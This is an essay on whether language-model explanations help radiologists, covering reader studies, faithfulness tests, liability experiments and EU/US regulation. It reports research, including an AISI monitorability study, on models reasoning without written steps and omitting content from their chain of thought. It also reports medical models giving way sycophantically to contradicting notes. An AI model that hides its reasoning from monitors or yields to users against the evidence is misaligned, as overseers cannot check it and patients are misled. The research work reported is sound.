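At the Stockholm meetings, radiologists had a score and an outline for each mammogram that only the AI had flagged, but nobody could tell them what was suspicious about the breast. A language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and produces new text, could state a reason, and many of these models now accept images too. If a radiologist asks about a mass, the model can write that its edge is spiky, rephrase this for a medical student, and reply when the radiologist objects that the spikes are only overlapping tissue.

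The reasons a language model states alongside its answer look much more like a colleague's account than a saliency map does. They also seem to meet two conditions that earlier tools mostly did not, because the model can fit its text to the recipient and write something different when the recipient does not understand.

### Step-by-step reasons

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasons help radiologists. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the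 five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's mistakes in the advice.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. The list of five possible diagnoses raised accuracy by only 2.5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

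Part of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave little explanation. The step-by-step group stayed ahead after the researchers adjusted for this. But when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and 90 per cent with little explanation, and they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. They note that this comparison leaves out cases in which the advice could have made the most difference.

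Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the advice was correct. Their figures on how often radiologists followed it only partly support this:

| Format | Followed a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | Followed a correct diagnosis with a faulty explanation | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 90% | 81% | 31% |
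| List of five | 88% | 75% | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% | 94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with step-by-step reasoning and with little explanation, so the reasoning does not seem to have helped them reject bad advice. Mistakes in the reasoning also did not stop them from accepting a correct diagnosis. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their scores. However, these percentages come from few cases. Only four of the step-by-step diagnoses were wrong, and the explanation formats did not all give wrong diagnoses for the same patients.

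The list of five possible diagnoses did badly, even though doctors routinely compare several. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities.

In one case, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in the eye socket and growths in her liver and elsewhere. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, correctly concluded that a melanoma of the eye had spread. In a step headed "Pathological Confirmation", it wrote only that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis. It gave no laboratory result, so the step confirmed nothing. A pathologist who offered this at a cancer meeting would have to say what the tissue showed. The other steps took their facts from the written case description and added nothing about how the mass looked on the scan. A radiologist could check them against the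 description, but they would not help her point to anything in the image.

### Good reasons for wrong answers

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 experiment in which Jiyoung Song and colleagues used newer models. Ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with suggestions from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions and was right 76 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o worked from the images and was right 27 per cent of the time. When the stated reasons were of higher quality, readers were less likely to reject correct suggestions, but their odds of accepting wrong ones rose by 71 per cent. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

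In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in her chest wall. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and four of five readers accepted this. Its reasons scored four out of five for quality. They described a well-defined nodule that crossed the lining of the lung and the space between the ribs, and that showed up strongly after contrast dye was injected. But the tumour she actually had, a solitary fibrous tumour, can look like this too, so these features gave no reason to prefer the sarcoma. A reader could have checked each claim against the scan, found it true, and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

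Some of the content of a model's reasons may also come from the person who receives them. AuntMinnie reports another experiment, in which 12 doctors described what they saw on 40 brain MRI scans, and GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses from their descriptions. The accuracy of the suggestions closely tracked the quality of the descriptions. If a doctor mistakes a blood vessel for a tumour and describes it as one, the model will produce reasons about a tumour. She may then mistake her own observation, repeated by the model, for independent support, much as Garfinkel's students credited the counsellor who gave random answers with ideas they had supplied themselves.

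Citations let a doctor open the source and quote it to a colleague, but they may not solve this problem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested answers with citations on 46 dermatology physicians. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw answers from a system called CORA with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

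Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. But the result is a warning about the fifth condition for a good account, because a physician can reuse a citation in front of a colleague just as easily when it supports the wrong answer.

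### Asking for more

The doctors in Spitzer's and Chanda's experiments read text but could not ask questions about it. In *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people could ask whatever they liked. The 60 participants, who were not AI experts, saw saliency maps and similar explanations of image classifiers. A third of them discussed the explanations with EMCEE, a language model trained for this purpose. Another third used the ordinary version of the same model, and the rest read background material. EMCEE's users improved most at understanding the explanations and at using them to choose the best classifier. They also came to trust the explanations more.

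This is good evidence that follow-up questions help, at least for beginners. But EMCEE could produce false answers. The researchers trained it on conversations that the model had generated, and used another program to filter out false statements. That program classified 79.5 per cent of test sentences correctly, so it probably missed some false statements. EMCEE was also separate from the image classifiers it explained. It worked from a description of each classifier and its explanation, much as the tutor Stephen in Lausanne explained the radiomics platform from what he knew about it.

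Stephen could also see that Carl's real problem was not the one he had asked about. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) found in *Explanation Navigator* that an ordinary conversational system can fail to do this. They interviewed nine people about charts that explained a model's decisions on raising credit card limits. The participants usually understood what a chart showed, but when they wanted to know something it did not show, they often made up an answer without noticing. For example, one kind of chart shows how an applicant's score would change if one factor changed, and participants used the shape of its curve to judge how important that factor had been in the decision.

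The researchers then let participants question a language model that chose a suitable chart for each question. This did not reliably correct their mistakes, because a correct answer to a new question can leave an earlier misunderstanding in place. So they redesigned the system to point out when someone drew a conclusion the chart could not support, explain why, and only then offer another chart. In an online study with 316 people, the new version made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions.

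A radiologist could make a similar mistake with a Grad-CAM map by taking a blank area to mean healthy tissue. She would not feel confused, so she would have no reason to ask about it. A system that only answers questions cannot repair a misunderstanding like this, but a colleague looking at the same screen might hear her say "nothing there" and correct her.

Mathur and Desai illustrate a different difficulty with an invented traveller, David, who tells a travel assistant that he is bringing a child and likes the outdoors. When he asks why it recommended a destination, it cites those remarks. David is satisfied, but he cannot tell whether his remarks affected the recommendation or the assistant used them afterwards to justify it.

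### Did the reasons produce the answer?

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the question "How did the AI decide?" from "Why does this make sense?" They imagine a hospital system that recommends lowering a patient's dose of blood pressure medicine. A conventional explanation lists each factor's contribution as a number, with +0.12 for age, +0.15 for kidney tests and −0.08 for recent blood pressure readings. A language model might instead write that the readings have been good for a month and the patient's kidney function has declined somewhat, so a lower dose would be sensible.

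The written version is far easier for a doctor to check and to repeat to the patient. But it leaves out age and gives the blood pressure readings as a reason for the lower dose, although a minus sign normally means they counted against it. Meske and colleagues want such explanations to make medical sense, not to expose the calculation. This one may make medical sense, but it would still mislead a doctor who wanted to know what the system relied on.

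One way to test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful is to add a hint to the question. Suppose a model is given a chest X-ray and answers that the heart is a normal size. Researchers ask again, adding that a radiologist thinks the heart is enlarged, and the model now answers "enlarged". If this happens consistently, the hint changed the answer. The stated reasons for the new answer are then unfaithful if they include the width of the heart but not the radiologist's opinion, even if they sound sensible.

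Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) describe in *Position, Not Provenance* how Moll and colleagues used this method on chest X-rays. The hints were a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box on the image. Written hints changed the explanations more than visual ones did, and more accurate answers did not necessarily come with better explanations. The method detects only influences that researchers think to plant. A model's explanations could mention every planted hint but omit its reliance on the style of one hospital's labels.

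Bhowal and Mahanta changed the reasoning instead. They asked two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, questions about scans, and then altered one clinical detail in the reasoning each had written. For instance, they might turn "no fluid around the lung" into "fluid around the lung", so that the reasoning pointed to a different answer. They put the altered text back as if the model had just written it, and let the model complete the answer. The score was:

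faithfulness score = answers that changed to match the altered reasoning / alterations that implied a different answer

When a detail in the written reasoning was altered, LLaVA-Med's answer followed from the altered reasoning in 73.5 per cent of cases and MedGemma's in 61.6 per cent, so the reasoning affected most answers. Both models did worst when the altered detail was the side, left or right, which is a serious weakness because surgeons act on that word.

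A model's reasoning could get a high faithfulness score and still describe the scan incorrectly. For example, a model can write about fluid that is not there and then draw the conclusion that would follow if it were. Its reasons are faithful because they produced the answer, but they are false. The radiologist can catch this error by looking at the scan, but she cannot tell from the scan whether the reasoning produced the answer.

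More capable models may depend even less on what they write. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. One of their tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models in the test.

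Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without writing their reasoning down. AISI also found in tests that recent models can more easily omit specified content from their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

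These researchers studied mathematics problems, which are very different from mammograms. But if a model can reach a difficult answer without written reasoning, the paragraph next to a diagnosis may have played no part in producing it. Future models may therefore give better diagnoses while the reasons they state become weaker evidence of how they reached them.

### Giving way under challenge

Repair also requires some steadiness. A good colleague who has suggested a possible cancer may well withdraw the suggestion if the radiologist objects, "That's a scar, she had surgery there." If the radiologist says only "I don't think so", the colleague should look again but not change her mind just to be agreeable.

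Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions, 80 of them right, and a radiologist objects to every one. If the model withdraws half of the right suggestions and half of the wrong ones, it withdraws 40 right and 10 wrong. The withdrawn suggestions are then right 80 per cent of the time, just like the rest, so the radiologist learns nothing from a withdrawal. If the model instead withdraws 8 of the right suggestions and 16 of the wrong ones, two-thirds of the withdrawn suggestions are wrong, so her objections have helped to identify errors.

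Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user rather than answer accurately. Bhowal and Mahanta cite EchoBench, an evaluation that found substantial sycophancy in medical models that read images. The models' answers varied with how much authority the user seemed to have. In such tests, users with different levels of authority may also say different things, so Bhowal and Mahanta kept the words the same and changed only the label. They showed each model a scan with text that contradicted its earlier reasoning, and labeled the text as evidence, a senior radiologist's note, a medical student's note, or the model's own earlier finding.

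LLaVA-Med switched to the answer implied by the text in 34.3 per cent of cases when the text was labelled "evidence", but in only 16 per cent when it was labelled as the model's own finding. Whether the note came from a senior radiologist or a student made no detectable difference. MedGemma changed its answer in a little under half of cases, and slightly more often when the note came from the senior radiologist.

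Some of this is reasonable, because a senior radiologist's note is evidence, and better evidence than a student's. The test also differs from an argument between colleagues, because the models did not see their own earlier answers and the researchers did not limit the test to initially correct answers. But it shows how easily a line of text can outweigh a scan. A radiologist who types her own opinion before asking for a second one could fail to get an independent answer.

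Doctors also give way, as Chanda's physicians often did when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer. But colleagues learn who gives way easily and can allow for it. Users can learn how easily a model gives way as part of its system biography, but this knowledge holds only until an update changes the model's behaviour.

### People misreport their reasons too

People are often wrong about why they made a decision, so it may seem unfair to expect a machine to report its reasons faithfully. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people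 who explain their own behaviour often pick a plausible cause, as an onlooker would.

Radiologists would probably fail a hint test as well. In the English screening data, second readers were more likely to recall a woman if they could see that the first reader had recalled her. A second reader might have written "spiky margin" on the form and believed that this was the whole reason for the recall. Colleagues' accounts are often unfaithful in this way, so faithfulness cannot be what makes them useful.

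A human account can still work when the stated reason isn't what originally persuaded the speaker, because giving it commits her to it. A radiologist who writes "the lines go straight through it" commits herself to a claim about the breast, and to the view that this is a good enough reason not to recall the woman. Her colleagues can hold her to both by asking her to show them the lines, or by asking why she recalled another woman last week whose shadow looked the same. If the lines turn out to stop at the centre, she has to withdraw the claim, and if this happens often, her colleagues will stop relying on her and the director may step in.

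The commitment also affects what she does next. Once she has given this reason, she will find it awkward to ignore the same feature in the next mammogram, so even a reason she thought of afterwards can come to guide her decisions. This is an argument rather than a finding, and the screening research did not measure how often it happens. Colleagues also do not always demand a reason. The senior reader who scribbled out a trainee's recall gave none, and apparently nobody made him give one.

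A language model loses nothing comparable when it withdraws a reason. Its next reply can contain an apology and the opposite reason, stated just as fluently, and its reply to the next radiologist need not be consistent with either reason. This problem of backing, the fourth condition, arises whether or not a machine can really assert anything. It matters most for a subtle cancer or an uncertain diagnosis, when a radiologist cannot settle the question by looking at the image and would have to rely on someone's word.

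A hospital could enforce some consistency from outside the model. For example, staff could collect the cases in which a model's output stated that a smooth margin made a mass harmless, and check how the model had classified other masses with smooth margins. If it had classified many of them as suspicious without giving another reason, radiologists would know not to rely on that explanation. But a radiologist who had already repeated it to a surgeon would still have to defend it herself.

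## Who answers when AI advice was wrong

Suppose a 61-year-old man has a chest CT scan, and an AI tool finds a nodule 7 millimetres across. The tool scores it as benign, with a written explanation that its edge is smooth and it has not grown since a scan two years earlier. The radiologist compares the two scans, agrees, and reports that the patient needs no further tests. Eighteen months later the nodule proves to be lung cancer. When her colleagues remeasure it on both scans, they find it had grown by about a millimetre, little enough to pass for measurement error.

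This case is invented. Its explanation was clear, specific to the patient and easy to repeat, so the case tests backing, the fourth condition for a good account. Somebody has to justify the claim that the nodule was benign, and who has to do it depends partly on who is asking.

### The patient

The patient will probably ask why nobody followed up the nodule. The radiologist can answer for her own part by showing him the two scans and the measurements she relied on, which another radiologist can check. She cannot tell him why the tool gave the nodule a low score, because the tool's written explanation may have had little to do with how it calculated that score.

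Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, interviewed 40 staff of one National Health Service (NHS) trust in the English Midlands. One doctor asked about alerts with no visible logic, "how do I explain that to my patient?" The radiologist in the invented case could pass on the tool's explanation, but she had to defend it herself once she had signed the report.

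Of the 40 staff, 28 thought that clinicians should bear responsibility for what happens to patients, and 23 thought that developers or the institution should share it, so at least 11 held both views. The two views are compatible because a doctor can accept that the patient should come to her first and still want the developer to share responsibility. The study covered one trust, and its participants included only three radiology specialists and no patients.

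Cano Abadía and Goisauf (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, cite a survey in which men having prostate scans placed responsibility with hospitals first, then radiologists, then developers. Radiologists are divided. According to *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent of respondents to a European Society of Radiology survey expected the radiologist to carry the legal responsibility for a bad outcome, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

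### The hospital

The hospital can ask the radiologist how she reached her decision and whether she looked at the older scan before or after seeing the tool's answer. It can ask the manufacturer how often the tool wrongly calls this kind of nodule benign, and it can check its own records for what was on her screen that day.

One administrator told Nouis and colleagues that staff log every AI recommendation and whether anyone overrides it, and investigate if they see consistent errors. In the invented case, the log would record that the tool and the radiologist agreed. This would look like a success until somebody linked it to the later diagnosis. Clinicians in the same study worried that AI logs were not part of the NHS process for investigating serious incidents, so the link might never be made.

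The hospital can get more information from the manufacturer before it buys the tool than after an error. Cano Abadía and Goisauf report that radiology AI products on the European market often lack public documentation of their training data and limitations. A hospital that did not insist on this information before buying may be unable to answer the patient either.

### The court

Missing a cancer is not always negligent. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* distinguishes negligent failures to report an abnormality from understandable ones, and notes that the difference is hard to explain to a jury. Once someone points out a lesion, laypeople can see it too, and they wonder how a specialist missed it. The extra millimetre in the invented case would look far more important in a courtroom than it did at the time.

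Michael Bernstein and his colleagues tested how AI affects such judgements in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions. One did not mention AI, and the others varied what the AI had found and whether jurors learned its error rate. The university gives these results for the brain bleed:

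| What jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The second row is closest to the invented case, where the tool and the radiologist made the same mistake. The AI's agreement did little to help the radiologist's defence. If the five groups were about the same size, each had about 260 people, and a difference of six points could easily be due to chance.

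Telling jurors the AI's overall error rate helped the radiologist much more than the AI's agreement with her on the case. Bernstein's explanation is that people imagine AI is always right, so learning that it makes mistakes gives them more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it. But in these two rows the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Perhaps jurors reasoned that if a tool that rarely misses a bleed had missed this one, the bleed must have been hard to see. The experiment did not test whether a plausible written reason would also have helped.

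Jurors were harshest when the AI had been right and the radiologist had overruled it. This matters for decisions like those in Stockholm, where few of the women flagged only by the AI were recalled after the meetings. In a country with jury trials, a woman who was not recalled and later developed cancer could point to the flag in court. Radiologists who know this have a reason to follow up an AI's flags even when they see nothing wrong, which would mean more unnecessary tests.

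How the radiologist works also affects the verdict. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment in which the radiologist again overruled a correct AI. Nearly 75 per cent of mock jurors thought she had failed in her duty if she read the scan once, compared with 53 per cent if she read it twice. As AJMC (2026) points out, nobody knows whether a second reading would help her when the AI has missed the abnormality too.

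In Germany, the judge usually appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive. For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) therefore presented the same hypothetical lawsuit to laypeople in both countries and to German doctors. In the lawsuit, a patient with ovarian cancer was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

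When the advice matched standard care, American laypeople rated doctors who accepted it 5.45 on average and doctors who rejected it 4.74. German doctors rated them 6.03 and 5.31, respectively. When the advice departed from standard care, accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings. The American results match those of an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021).

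If it is standard practice to leave a smooth nodule alone when it has not grown, these results favour the radiologist in the invented case. But choosing a dose is different from reading a scan, and the researchers told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which a real court would have to decide. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that opaque tools make it harder to establish what caused an error. Here, the court would want to know whether the radiologist would have ordered another scan if the tool had given no advice. Experiments showing that wrong advice misleads radiologists on average cannot establish that it misled this one.

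The patient could also sue the manufacturer. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes this easier, because it treats software as a product and lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence. In some technically complex cases, courts may also presume that the product was defective. But the directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it, so it would probably come too late for this patient.

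### The regulator in Europe

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, here the hospital. The Act normally classifies AI tools that read scans as high-risk because they are medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale.

*Article 13*, as summarised by the European Commission, requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to understand its output and use it properly, and to state its purpose, accuracy and limitations. *Article 14*, in the Commission's text of the Act, requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. According to *Deployer obligations*, by the Austrian regulator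 RTR, the hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The provider and the hospital in the invented case could have done all this without preventing the error. The radiologist knew that the tool made mistakes, understood its output and was free to reject it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of the Act's reference to automation bias, and note that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of this bias. But a radiologist can be aware of the bias and still be unable to tell whether she is agreeing with the tool for good reasons in a particular case.

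These duties will not apply to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Before then, the manufacturer has to comply with the older law on medical devices.

The Act also contains a right to an explanation, but it does not cover this patient. *Article 86*, in the Commission's text, lets people ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. This is close to what the patient wants to know, but the right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and border control and takes effect on 2 December 2027. Medical devices come under Annex I. A system that sorts emergency patients might fall under both annexes, but a tool that assesses nodules normally would not.

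The law on keeping records might not help him either. According to the Commission's summary of Article 26, deployers must keep a system's logs for at least six months and report incidents to the provider and the authorities. His cancer appeared after eighteen months, by which time a hospital that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted the record of what the tool displayed.

Lawmakers may loosen these rules further. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, also lets the Commission limit some of them where medical device law gives equal protection. The Commission's December 2025 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further and move medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks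 to ease AI Act burden* (2025) explains. The July 2026 regulation left them in Section A.

### The regulator in the United States

In American law, whether a clinician can review the reasons for a program's advice matters only for deciding which programs are exempt from regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software. It also must not analyse medical images.

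A program that reads the text of a radiologist's report and recommends a follow-up scan, showing her the guideline it used, might therefore qualify. The tool in the invented case would not, however good its explanation, because it analysed a CT scan. The Food and Drug Administration would regulate it as a device whether or not it passed the test of independent review.

The tool probably would not have passed the test anyway. The radiologist could check whether the nodule had a smooth edge and whether it had grown, but not whether the score was based on those features.

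Regulators in the US and Europe mainly consider whether a tool is safe enough to sell. A single missed cancer cannot settle that, since even an acceptable tool will miss some, so regulators depend on hospitals to report enough cases to reveal a pattern. If a hospital records a missed cancer as the radiologist's mistake, the regulator may never learn that the tool missed it too.

### When nobody seems to be at fault

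Suppose an investigation finds that the radiologist was careful, the hospital had tested the tool on its own scans, and the manufacturer had been honest about the tool's errors. It may still seem that somebody should answer for the harm, though nobody fits the role. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the term covers four different problems.

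The first is a gap in culpability, which arises when nobody knew enough or had enough control to deserve blame. It is probably the least troubling, because careful radiologists missed cancers long before AI, and some countries compensate patients without requiring proof of fault. A gap in moral accountability arises when people cannot explain to one another what they did and why. The radiologist can explain most of her decision, but not the AI's score that may have influenced it. If the hospital is public, there may also be a gap in public accountability, because citizens are entitled to know why the hospital chose this tool and how it checks the tool.

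The last gap concerns active responsibility, which means recognising one's duties in advance and acting on them. Perhaps nobody at the hospital had the job of finding out how the tool handles slow-growing cancers. The manufacturer assumed that radiologists would catch them, and the radiologists assumed that the manufacturer had tested for them. Closing this gap, unlike the other three, could have helped the patient before he was harmed.

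Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for meaningful human control, because they do not think one new law or a more explainable algorithm would close all four gaps. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people involved, and its results must be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and her own responsibility for it. In the invented case, the result is easy to trace to the radiologist, whose name is on the report, but she did not know how the tool measured growth. A hospital can make a result traceable by having somebody sign for it, without giving that person the understanding that would make the arrangement fair.

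### Explanations that people owe

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2020), Mark Coeckelbergh argues for explainable AI from the perspective of the person affected. He holds that someone responsible for an action is also responsible to another person, who may demand reasons. Explainable AI matters, in his view, because it helps people give those reasons.

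This entitles the patient to an explanation even if nobody was negligent, and even if a more explainable tool would have been no more accurate. It also limits what the tool has to provide, because the explanation has to come from a person. A heatmap sent to his home would not be enough. He needs somebody to tell him what the scan showed, what part the tool played and why they decided against another scan, and to stay to answer his questions. The radiologist can do this only if the hospital and the manufacturer have given her enough information, so they owe her that information.

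In *Putting explainable AI in context* (2022), Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning doubt that either an accuracy score or an explanation of each output gives clinicians what they need. They propose institutional explanations, which the organisations that design and deploy a tool might owe the clinician who uses it. Such an explanation says why she should rely on the tool in her setting. It covers the tool's built-in assumptions, how people tested it, which accuracy measures they used and how they look for failures.

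Suppose the hospital had tested the tool on nodules whose outcomes it already knew, and 3 of the 300 that the tool called benign were cancers. The radiologist would then know that about 1 per cent of the tool's benign results were wrong, which is also the kind of figure that helped the defendant in Bernstein's experiment. But that figure is an average over all kinds of nodule. If 20 of the 300 had grown by about a millimetre and 2 of those 20 were cancers, the error rate for that group would be 10 per cent, which is a much better reason to order another scan.

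The narrower figure is more relevant to this patient, but much less certain. With only 20 nodules, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent. An institutional explanation that fits the case more closely is based on fewer past cases. Even if the rate were known to be exactly 10 per cent, the radiologist could not tell from it whether this nodule was one of the cancers.

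### Has the tool asserted anything?

The sentence "no growth since the earlier scan" looks like an assertion, a speech act that commits the speaker to the truth of what she says. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI Assertion* (2025) that current language models cannot make assertions. To assert something, an entity must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn think that some models, trained to give correct answers, may meet the first requirement, but that none meets the second, because assertion is a social practice with norms and nobody can hold a model to them.

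Some people are also hard to sanction. A dying man can assert that he hid the money, even though nobody will be able to punish him if he lied. Butlin and Viebahn's defenders could reply that he has spent his life in a practice where lies have consequences. Another objection is that developers penalise a model for false answers during training. But a radiologist who catches the tool in an error cannot penalise it herself, and if the developer later changes the model, that still does not penalise the tool that misled her.

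Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertions, which a person or company makes through an AI system. The manufacturer would then be the one asserting the sentence about the nodule. But nobody at the company has seen the scan, and the tool's instructions probably state that the radiologist makes the decision. The company is better placed to assert something general, such as that 99 per cent of the tool's reassuring answers are right. It can stand behind that claim, which can be true even though the sentence about this nodule was false. The radiologist becomes the first speaker to answer for that sentence when she signs her report.

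### The comparison with a laboratory test

An AI tool's inability to answer for its advice may not be a defect. When a laboratory reports a patient's potassium level, the laboratory answers for the number, and nobody expects the analyser to justify it. Staff regularly test the machine on samples with known values, and a doctor who doubts a result can ask them to repeat it. If the number was wrong, the patient complains about the laboratory. On this view, it is enough if the manufacturer answers for the AI tool's design, the hospital for choosing and checking it, and the radiologist for her report.

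Radiologists already depend on machines they could not fully explain, including the scanner that computes a CT image from X-ray measurements. The view also fits the law, since the European and American rules place every duty on a person or an organisation. It also discourages people from using the tool to avoid blame. Cano Abadía and Goisauf warn that words such as "assistant" and "ally" can make a tool seem capable of bearing blame, and so weaken professionals' accountability. The people who answer for a tool can also act on the patient's complaint, for instance by paying compensation or rechecking everyone else whose nodule grew by a millimetre.

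The comparison is weaker for the tool's classification of the nodule. A potassium level is a measurement for the doctor to interpret, whereas "benign" is already the conclusion that the radiologist is there to reach. A biopsy report is a closer match, but it carries the name of a pathologist she can telephone. Testing an analyser on known samples is also easier than collecting scans that cover every way a cancer can resemble a harmless nodule. Running the scan through the tool again would not help much either, because the same software would normally give the same answer.

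Those who favour the comparison can reasonably reply that the tool should work more like a laboratory test. Instead of writing "no growth", it could have displayed its two measurements, 6 and 7 millimetres, with a margin of error of, say, 2 millimetres. The radiologist would have seen that growth was still possible, and could have given that as her reason for another scan. The tool's sentence was easier to read, but it left out this uncertainty, which might have changed her mind.

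The laboratory view seems right about who should answer for an error. Assigning part of the blame to the tool would not help the patient, and might leave the patient worse off if the people involved then felt less responsible. This view is less useful to the radiologist while she is still deciding.

### Before she signs the report

Developers and hospitals can supply much of what the tool lacks. The developer can report errors by size and type of nodule, show measurements with their margins of error, and tell hospitals what each update has changed. It can agree in the contract to pay part of the compensation when the tool contributes to a mistake. The hospital can record the radiologist's opinion before she sees the AI's, which would give a court some evidence of whether the advice changed her mind. It can keep the logs for as long as a patient might bring a claim, and compare them with later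 diagnoses. It can also name someone who knows the tool well and will take the radiologist's calls.

That person could tell her how the tool measures growth and which cancers it tends to miss, but not whether this nodule had grown, unless he is also a radiologist with the scans in front of him. When she signs, the manufacturer is answerable for the tool's error rate and the hospital for choosing the tool, but she alone is answerable for the claim that this man does not need another scan.

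A colleague who agreed with the radiologist's reading would also have to answer to the patient, or the court, if they were both wrong. She could ask him how sure he was about the measurement and what would change his mind. Hospitals cannot afford a second reading for every nodule, but they could require one when the measured change is within the margin of error. The colleague would have to measure the nodule before seeing her answer or the tool's, since otherwise he might just agree with them.
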